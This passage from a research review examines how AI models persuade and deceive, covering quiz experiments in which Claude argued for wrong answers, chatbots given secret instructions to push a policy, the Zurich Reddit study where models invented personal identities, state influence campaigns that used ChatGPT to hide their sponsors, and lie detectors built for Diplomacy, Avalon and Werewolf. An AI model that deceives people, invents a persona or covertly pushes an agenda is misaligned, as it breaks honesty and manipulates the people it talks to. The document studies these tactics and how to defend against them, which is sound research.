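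Knowing the listener may still help a model persuade. When the game displayed the bot's knowledge and values, o3 used them far better than people did. In the third experiment, o3 won 94% of games when it could see the target's survey answers and 43% when it could not, although this difference was no longer significant when the discarded games were included. o3 did not usually try to find out what its listeners knew or valued, but with most human listeners this did not hurt its results.

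The experiments also bear only indirectly on premise 3, because they test whether a persuader models what the target knows and wants, not what the target thinks the persuader wants. In the first experiment, the bot takes every statement at face value, so perceived interest plays no part. In the other two, the instructions told targets to listen to the other player to help them choose, so targets were probably not very suspicious, and a persuader that ignored suspicion would have lost little.

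### Belief as the default

Psychological research suggests that such trust is normal. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people accept what others say without considering that it might be deceptive, until something makes them suspicious. For example, they may have reason to think that the speaker has a motive to lie.

*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) illustrates this with a common trick in psychology experiments, in which a research assistant poses as an ordinary participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, mainly because it doesn't occur to them that anyone might be an impostor. In ordinary lie-detection experiments, by contrast, the researchers raise suspicion themselves by asking people to judge whether someone is lying. Even then, people are right only about 54% of the time and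 catch fewer than half the lies, according to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*.

Believing by default can be a sensible policy. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements are honest, and that a listener who scrutinises all of them recognises 60% of the truths and 48% of the lies. That listener judges about 59 statements correctly, 57 of them truths and 2 of them lies. Believing every statement would produce 95 correct judgements. Scrutiny is better only if lies are common, or if believing a lie does much more harm than doubting a truth.

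On this theory, most lies succeed because listeners do not look for a motive, so the liar does not have to disguise one. Perceived interest still matters in the theory, because a visible motive is one of the things that can end the listener's trust. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment in which people judged statements about sexual harassment. Most participants without background information believed all the statements. Learning of a possible motive to lie made people more doubtful, as premise 1 predicts, but not when the statement was of high quality.

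Suspicion does not remove the default entirely either. In a 1990 experiment by Levine and Steven McCornack, people warned about possible deception became less inclined to believe what they heard, but they still leaned towards belief. Later work showed that suspicious people catch more lies but also wrongly reject more truths, so their overall accuracy barely changes.

Some researchers doubt that a special default is needed to explain why people believe what they are told. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare truth-default theory with a Bayesian account, in which people give more weight to information they think is more revealing. The two accounts describe different mental processes, but a Bayesian listener who knows that most people are honest and sees no motive to lie will also believe what they hear, so under either account the liar does not need to consider how it looks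 to the listener.

Research on online information poses a bigger challenge, since it suggests people may be too sceptical rather than too trusting. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But such studies generally ask people to rate whether an item is true, and in Levine's theory that question is itself a trigger. The results therefore show how people respond when they are actively judging truth, which they may seldom do.

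### Facts about the listener and facts about the subject

Large experiments on political persuasion let us compare the value of knowing the listener with the value of having a lot to say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns.

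The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest was to include the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it in the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with the same kinds of details, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no version added more than 1 point. Across the conditions tested, conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average.

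Instructions to present facts and evidence helped much more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on information moved it by 10.60. Two techniques that depend on attention to the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences and feelings.

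Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across persuasion techniques, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive gain of about 0.3 points. If that relationship is causal, using all the personal information about a listener added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

This is strong evidence that a persuader can succeed without personal details about its listener, but weaker evidence that it can succeed without any model of the listener, because every language model could read and respond to what the participant wrote. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message. That advantage may come partly from answering the person's objections and partly from having room for more claims. None of the personal details concerned what the participant thought the language model or its operator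 stood to gain.

More persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o focused on information, the share of its claims that the fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also had a separate model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. In openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Like the reward schemes behind premise 5, this selection did not take truth into account.

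False claims did not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. Llama-3.1-405B made more false claims when told to use made-up information, but it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims added no persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The models apparently became less accurate because they made more claims, and listeners did not challenge the errors.

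### Against expert persuaders

Newer models can out-persuade people who are practised at reading an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers (who had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers) and 4.7 for random members of the public.

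The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. They matched the models only when the researchers limited the models' replies to about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Without the limits, the models wrote almost 300 words at once. The limits cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

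Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the volume of information gives AI its advantage. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups in the first two studies. But the limits also changed the length, speed and content of messages, so the experiment cannot prove that the claims themselves made the messages more persuasive. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the best persuaders succeed by fitting their message to the listener. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

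The advantage extended to fundraising in a further experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked for opinions again after five to ten months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

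The most telling result about lying is that participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A speaker indifferent to truth would therefore have lost almost no trust or persuasiveness with these listeners. But the experiments did not vary what the persuader seemed to gain, so they cannot show how persuasive it would have been if listeners had seen that it stood to gain.

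### Steering people to the wrong answer

Most of these persuaders were not instructed to deceive, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. In most groups, a partner tried to persuade them by chat to choose a particular answer. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned more for succeeding.

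When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some would have been wrong anyway, so the change in accuracy is a fairer measure. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deception lowered this by 15.1 percentage points and human deception by 7.8. Claude was also slightly better at steering people to the right answer (88.6% followed it, compared with 85.1% for human partners). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the earlier human partners at deception but not at honest persuasion.

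Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for people. It also used more words that express total certainty, such as "absolutely", and the researchers suggest that this confident tone explains part of its success. The 2026 comparison does not support that as a general explanation, because its models used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won.

The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful, but had no particular reason to think that the partner gained from misleading them. They learned to be careful as the quiz went on. At first, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human partners, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. At that rate it would have disappeared after about 13 questions. The lead shrank by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers, and did not clearly shrink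 when it argued for right ones.

Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people, who had presumably seen through the attempt, followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before it and 60.5% afterwards. In the same situation with human partners, the rate barely fell, from 60.0% to 59.1%. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and it is unclear why people forgave other people so readily. Claude's phrasing was more repetitive, which may have made its tactics easier to recognise.

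The drop still suggests that quiz takers were discounting Claude's arguments. Claude could not tell when a quiz taker had caught it lying unless the quiz taker said so. A more strategic liar might have argued for a few right answers against its interest to win back trust, but Claude could not choose when to be honest because the assignment was random.

### When a liar can ignore how it is seen

The more a listener trusts a liar, the less the liar needs to consider what its interests appear to be. In the earlier Diplomacy example, a Germany with complete trust in Austria believed even the least plausible warning. People in the persuasion experiments were less trusting, and most moved only partway toward their partner's view, but they seldom seem to have asked why their partner was arguing for it. With listeners like these, a speaker gains more from having plenty to say than from working out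 what they suspect.

A careless liar is also safer in a single encounter, because the listener has no record to compare the statement with and anything it learns later comes too late to affect that conversation. When the same listener returns, each exposed lie makes the next one harder, as it did for Claude within ten questions. Repetition has this effect only if the listener notices and remembers the lies, and some of the models in the promise-keeping games kept trusting partners who had deceived them round after round.

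The absence of a visible stake may matter most, because the other two conditions depend on it. A stranger who recommends a credit card can expect to be believed until the listener learns of the stranger's $1,000 bonus. After that, the liar is not protected even at a first meeting, and needs either a story that the bonus does not explain or one so good that the listener accepts it anyway.

Persuasion that takes no account of perceived interest can still work on people who have reason to be suspicious, but it works less well. When participants were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their side, its persuasive effect fell by 28%. ChatGPT did not know about the warning, so it could not adapt. This loss is large compared with the gain from personalisation, which was under 5% of the average effect in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in their subjects,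 countries and models, but it suggests that a persuader would benefit more from knowing what listeners suspect about it than from knowing their age, party and opinions.

These conditions depend partly on who is speaking. A company or government with an obvious stake in an argument may not need a cleverer story if it can hide its identity.

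## Hidden interests in covert influence campaigns

A government can try to change opinion abroad under its own name, but many readers will then ask what it stands to gain. A covert influence campaign is meant to keep them from asking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such campaigns as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics that hide the identity or intentions of the people behind them.

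### Changing the speaker instead of the story

The formula from the earlier Diplomacy example gives a rough idea of what a sponsor gains by hiding. Suppose a foreign government wants a trade deal to fail and claims that the deal will lead to job losses. A reader thinks this is 30% likely and sees only a 10% chance that the government shares his interests. The claim raises his belief to 32%. If the same claim comes from an institute that seems independent, and he sees a 70% chance that it shares his interests, his belief rises to 59%. To reach 59% under its own name, the government would need a claim that he already thought was 56% likely.

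The formula treats a message as a bare assertion, but an argument may also contain evidence that readers can judge for themselves. ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect on people who had read that it was biased against their side. Good arguments can therefore persuade readers who are somewhat suspicious of their source, so a campaign that has them gains less from hiding its source.

A campaign can hide its sponsor's interest by leaving the sponsor out, or fake an interest by inventing a speaker who has a different one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes both. One group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, requested cartoons criticising American trade policy that showed Donald Trump but not China's leader. Another group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity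 bills. Someone who pays those bills seems to share the reader's interest, and in the experiments on advice, people trusted advisers more when the advisers' rewards were linked to their own.

The complaint about bills could have been true, and the accounts posted it with links to genuine news stories, but they misled readers about who was complaining. Even when the people running a campaign are indifferent to whether its claims are true, they may still have to lie about who is making them.

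In the Russian case from August 2026, the apparent speaker was the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the site, not for its articles.

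They also told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. Fluent English conceals a foreign author, so improving the writing is hard to separate from hiding an interest. When the campaign did not use ChatGPT, its writing sometimes revealed its Russian origin. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

A more elaborate way to disguise an interest is to work through people who don't know about it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre that Russian operators apparently controlled through an invented person. The centre recruited people in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they worked for and did their research in good faith, so they would have answered questions about their motives honestly.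 They resemble Charlie in the story about the Cadbury takeover, who passes on Sarah's false tip because Andrew would not trust Sarah.

These campaigns are good evidence that people who set out to mislead care about who seems to be speaking, but weaker evidence that they care because readers discount claims from interested speakers. Social media companies remove foreign propaganda networks, and OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so operators would have to disguise themselves even if readers did not care who was speaking. In their work reports, the Chinese operators discuss both avoiding detection and making invented people seem trustworthy.

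### One message to a stranger

Someone who reads a single comment from a stranger can judge the writer only by name, style and what the writer claims about himself. The best-documented case comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on the forum without telling the users. Some replies drew on guesses about a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

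Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The comments came from 33 accounts and were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts seldom returned to the same discussion. The table shows how many comments contained each kind of appeal.

| Content of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claims an identity for the speaker, such as a job or a personal history | 42.9% |
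| Refers to an identity, such as the user's politics or age | 46.1% |
| Appeals to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the user | 93.3% |
| Concedes or agrees with something | 72.6% |

No person stood behind these accounts, so any job or personal history they claimed was invented. The models may not have tracked whether such claims were true, but the researchers knew they could not be. Invented experience suits a single encounter because a reader cannot look up a stranger's past the way they can look up a law. It also makes the speaker seem to have a reason for their opinion. The accounts hid the fact that their opinions did not come from anyone's experience. They did not need to hide that they were trying to persuade, because users of the forum expect that.

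Jaidka and Ahmed compared the models' comments with earlier studies of how people argue on the same forum. Most human comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. People agreed and disagreed about equally often, whereas the models nearly always disagreed with something. The comparison is only approximate, because the human comments came from other threads and a language model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison within the same threads.

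The evidence on persuasion is weak. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that they say changed their view, and publicly reported totals ran from 6 to 12 per account. These totals do not separate comments with an invented identity from those without one, so they cannot show whether the invented identities made comments more persuasive. The released comments are also not labeled with the model or instructions that produced them. Critics on the forum added that some of the users who replied might also have been bots.

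The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the public learned of it in April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum bans undisclosed automation, and that the accounts had profiled people and posed as professionals and victims of trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

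The secrecy may not have made the models more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, so participants presumably saw little point in arguing with it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* likewise reports that people were more open to opposing views when they thought the source was an AI.

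Authorship labels on political messages neither strengthened nor weakened the messages' effect in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 points whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

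Such labels tell readers what kind of author wrote a message, but not who gains from it. The warnings about ChatGPT's bias came closer to identifying an interest, and they made ChatGPT less persuasive. None of these experiments labelled a message as the work of a foreign government, so the benefit of hiding a state sponsor is inferred from those warnings. Readers might react more strongly to the name of a hostile state than to a warning that a chatbot is biased.

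When readers see only one message, the sender's apparent interest is one of the few things they can use to judge it, but they may never think about that interest. A plausible name and no visible sponsor may be enough to hide the sender's real interest.

### A long relationship with one person

Someone who talks to the same speaker for months can learn its interests from what it says. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is secretly promoting a policy, and that a chatbot doing so would speak well of the policy every time it came up, while a neutral one would do so half the time. Each favourable mention then doubles the odds of a hidden agenda, so the user should put the chance at 30% after three mentions and 63% after five. A covert persuader therefore has to limit how often it repeats its message to avoid being detected, which makes it less persuasive.

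In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of relationship in the field. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The instruction was to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, members of one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

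The table compares the covert argument with the open conversation. Standard deviations measure a change against how widely people's answers normally vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Participants who met the subject | 60% | All, by design |
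| Typical length of the passages about it | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Time between argument and survey | Up to eight weeks | None |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade, in standard deviations above a neutral chatbot | 0.13 | 1.55 |

On the full set of questions, the covert effect was a change of 1 percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

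The covert and open groups differed in much more than openness, so secrecy alone can't explain why the argument's effect was about ten times weaker in the covert group. Many people in that group never encountered the argument. The secret instruction raised the share who heard the intended side by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those it reached. The result, about 0.07 standard deviations, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing also mattered. The same calculation gives 0.14 for people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, but this group was not random, since it depended on what people had chosen to talk about.

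An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a secret instruction can work when the conversation stays on the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main obstacle in the longer experiment was probably that people seldom talked about anything relevant. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

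Hearing the argument more often did not make it more persuasive either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the bottom third, but their views did not change more. A few sentences in a conversation about something else may be a weak argument, however often the chatbot repeats them.

Participants in the open conversation knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed many of their minds. This is a problem for any theory in which recognizing persuasion is enough to resist it. Premise 1 is only that people discount a speaker who seems to gain from being believed, and a chatbot in a university survey had no obvious stake in basic income. A company that sells AI might seem to have one. Velez and colleagues chose the subject partly because AI developers have taken an interest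 in basic income as a response to job losses.

Even users of the restrained covert version were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it and used it about as much. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which ordinary customers would not expect.

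Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found a real campaign that favoured sustained engagement over posts that spread quickly. The researchers thought this approach was harder to detect and potentially more effective. The field experiment gives little support to the idea that it is more effective, though an invented friend who shares someone's politics may have more chances to influence them than a chatbot that helps plan trips.

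Perceived interest matters more in a long relationship than in a single message, because the listener has time to notice which side the speaker always favors, and discovering a hidden interest casts doubt on everything the speaker has said before.

### A public argument with fact-checkers

In public, people who want to disprove a claim can also often test it without knowing who is behind it, so a hidden interest protects a checkable falsehood much less than in private. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

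Later corrections reversed the effect. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after a conversation against the theory but changed little after one in favour of it. People may be more careful about what they repeat when others can challenge it. If so, a falsehood that persuades someone in a private conversation may not spread further.

When a claim is hard to check, its apparent source matters a great deal. The authority of a leaked document, for example, depends on where it seems to come from. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

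Fact-checkers can investigate the speaker too. The Burke Institute's website named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. An invented institution makes more claims about itself than an anonymous account does, and once one of them is shown to be false, readers have a reason to doubt the rest.

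### What reach real campaigns have had

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign at 1 stays within a single community or platform, and one at 6 triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. None of the first five campaigns OpenAI reported, in 2024, scored above 2. The table shows four cases from 2026.

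| Reported | Apparent speaker | Probable origin | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Americans worried about electricity bills | China | No higher than Category 2, with little genuine engagement |
| August | Expert institute in Israel | Russia | Low end of Category 3 |
| October | Research centre on India and Latin America | Russia | Category 5, with fact-checks and official denials |
| October | Seven independent journalists | Iran | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

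Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Category 5 rating was the highest OpenAI had given to a campaign it disrupted. The Iranian operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. But one outlet that ran articles by their invented journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that, in OpenAI's investigation, stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

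In these four cases, stories spread further when the campaign put more effort into the apparent speaker. But an established outlet gives a story its audience as well as its reputation, so the cases don't show how much of the difference came from trust. The more elaborate campaigns may also have had more money. Finally, the scale measures how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it, and a fact-check can spread a false story while refuting it.

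A campaign's apparent reach may be part of the deception. OpenAI rated one earlier campaign at Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI also warned that an account in another campaign, with 17,000 followers, showed signs of having been hijacked from a previous owner.

People who report on influence campaigns also have interests. Much of what OpenAI knows about the Russian operation comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, and they had good reason to exaggerate. As CyberScoop points out, OpenAI is not a neutral party when it exposes a campaign against data centres in the United States, because it wants to build them there. Its report is more credible because it does not claim that foreign propaganda created the opposition to data centres.

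Developers also see only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. An Anthropic representative says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users the company had blocked moved to openly available models, which people can run without a developer watching.

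### An early forecast

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that language models would make text cheaper, which would attract more propagandists, strengthen firms that sell propaganda and increase the scale of covert influence campaigns. They also expected messages to become more persuasive and harder to detect, and thought that new tactics such as one-to-one chatbots might emerge.

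The predictions about production have been the most accurate. Operators now order comments in bulk and in several languages. Those behind the complaints about electricity bills probably worked for a private company with government clients, but one such company does not show that the influence-for-hire business has grown. OpenAI thought the October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier.

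Goldstein and colleagues predicted that language models would make campaigns harder to detect, because investigators often caught them by their copied text, which a model could replace with fresh wording. The prediction has had a mixed record. Operators who used ChatGPT gave OpenAI a new way to find them, and an inquiry into AI-generated posts led the company to the Burke Institute. Campaigns that run a model on their own computers avoid this risk, and nobody knows how many there are.

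One-to-one persuasion has so far appeared mainly in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the models' success at persuasion in laboratories has not carried over to the real world. The field experiment on basic income supports this for chatbots that people use for other purposes. The threat reports are weaker evidence because they measure attention rather than changes of mind, and they omit undetected campaigns.

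Goldstein and colleagues also listed what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience open to it. Capable models are now easy to access, but distribution has been harder. In remarks reported by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, said that operators who can generate content will still struggle unless they can put it in front of people "in a way that seems credible". The invented institutes and journalists of 2026 were attempts to solve that problem, and most of the work they required had little to do with writing.

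## How listeners can detect and resist a disguised interest

If a lie convinces by fitting the interest the listener thinks the speaker has, listeners can defend themselves by working out the speaker's real interest. They may find clues in the offer itself, in what the speaker wants others to believe, in the speaker's conduct over time, or in a disclosure the speaker has to make. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in games and laboratories.

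### Pricing an offer

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a lie detector for Diplomacy based on bait, switch and edge. It identifies messages in which one player asks another for specific moves. A parser translates each message into a formal notation for who does what, and the program extracts the moves the proposer requests and those it promises. The program then calculates bait, switch and edge using scores from Cicero's value function.

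England's offer to Germany in the Richelieu game illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose Germany expects a score of 0.26 if it accepts and England keeps its promise, and 0.20 if it follows its own plan instead. The bait is the difference, 0.06. If Germany accepts and England attacks, Germany expects only 0.12, so the switch is 0.14. England expects 0.25 from attacking if Germany has accepted and 0.15 if it has not, so the edge is 0.10. All three numbers are positive, as expected of an offer that is too good to be true. A small neural network uses them, along with a numerical summary of the message's wording, to determine whether to flag the message.

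The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from the human games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, giving it a precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) of 0.950 and a recall (the share of lies that it flagged) of 0.238. The language model Llama 3.1, which was given the board, the message and the moves Cicero predicted, had a recall of 0.551 but a precision of only 0.095. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 true ones, largely because it treated departures from Cicero's predictions as signs of deceit.

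The detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal it could assign a value to. Players also lie by feigning loyalty, inventing excuses and withholding information. Only about a third of the lies in the full collection concerned moves. When the researchers corrected the parser's mistakes by hand, recall rose only to 0.300.

In the one false alarm, Germany kept its promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre, though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. The edge measures how tempting a betrayal is, so it can flag a speaker who is tempted but stays honest.

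In a larger set of games involving people and Cicero, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of those to be lies. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so they may have counted some honest changes of plan as lies. The main comparison also lacks a version of the detector that uses only the wording, so it is uncertain how much bait, switch and edge contribute. Outside a game, few listeners have a program that can put a value on each side's options.

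### Asking what a suspect wants others to believe

In Avalon, players rarely offer trades whose value a program could calculate, so a listener has to rely on accusations, excuses and votes. Saad and colleagues built the AVCORP collection to train a model to do this. It contains 5,000 utterances, nearly all written by language models, from 250 games.

One Good player in each game acts as the investigator and writes a structured report after every round. For each other player, the report gives the case for them being Good and for them being Evil, a level of suspicion, and what they seem to believe. For strong suspects, it adds what the suspect wants others to believe and why. In one example, after a two-member quest fails, one member deflects an accusation, and the investigator infers that this player expects the confusion to delay a firm accusation.

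Saad and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate such reports from 225 games, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In the remaining 25 games, a detector had to name exactly the two Evil players by the end.

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
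| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with the same prompt | 12 |

Naming two players at random would solve about four games. With so few games, a lead of one or two means little, but a model with 8 billion parameters did at least as well as much larger ones.

It did less well on 20 games that people had played. The best trained version solved seven of them, while the untrained model solved four with the same prompt and eight with a different one. Training helped the model find Evil players round by round, but also made it more likely to accuse players. The trained version wrongly named an average of 1.13 Good players per round, up from 0.79 without training.

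The artificial dialogue may explain part of the gap. The researchers assigned each speaker a tactic, and in the first round skilled Evil players drew theirs from a list that skilled Good players never used. A detector could learn to recognise these tactics without learning much about how people lie.

It is also unclear how much the second-order beliefs helped, because Saad and colleagues did not train a version without them. The reinforcement reward depended on whether the investigator reserved these beliefs for strong suspects, but not on whether the beliefs were correct. The most helpful change was rewarding the model for assigning players to the right side and suspecting Evil players more than Good ones, which raised the best detector's score from 12 games to 18.

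### Listening for a liar's wording

A simpler defence would be to listen for telltale words. *Tells of a Lying Machine* looked for them in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. It mainly compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles have different things to talk about.

Werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty than villagers did, but also slightly more expressing uncertainty, so a confident tone is a poor guide to who is a werewolf. Their apparently greater use of emotional language was due almost entirely to the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence"). Human raters found that werewolves were more likely to defend themselves at excessive length and to present themselves as reliable or fair.

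Five language models then tried to tell werewolves from villagers by a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples of each. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lies are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so such a judge would mostly accuse honest people there. If 5 statements in 100 were lies and the judge was right about 70% of both lies and truths, it would flag 32 statements, of which only three or four would be lies.

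Even this may be too generous, because nobody checked which statements were false, and werewolves can tell the truth just as villagers can be wrong. In a separate test, a simple program distinguished villagers from good players with special roles 89.8% of the time, although neither group contained werewolves. A player's role evidently affects the wording a great deal, whether or not the player is lying. The study also had no human players for comparison, so the patterns may not be unique to machines.

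### Noticing behaviour that fits no known type

Listeners can learn more from a series of actions than from a single statement. But in the 12-round game about splitting money, the strategic sender could make very low offers and still pass as random. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, so later offers, however low, are never evidence against the sender being random.

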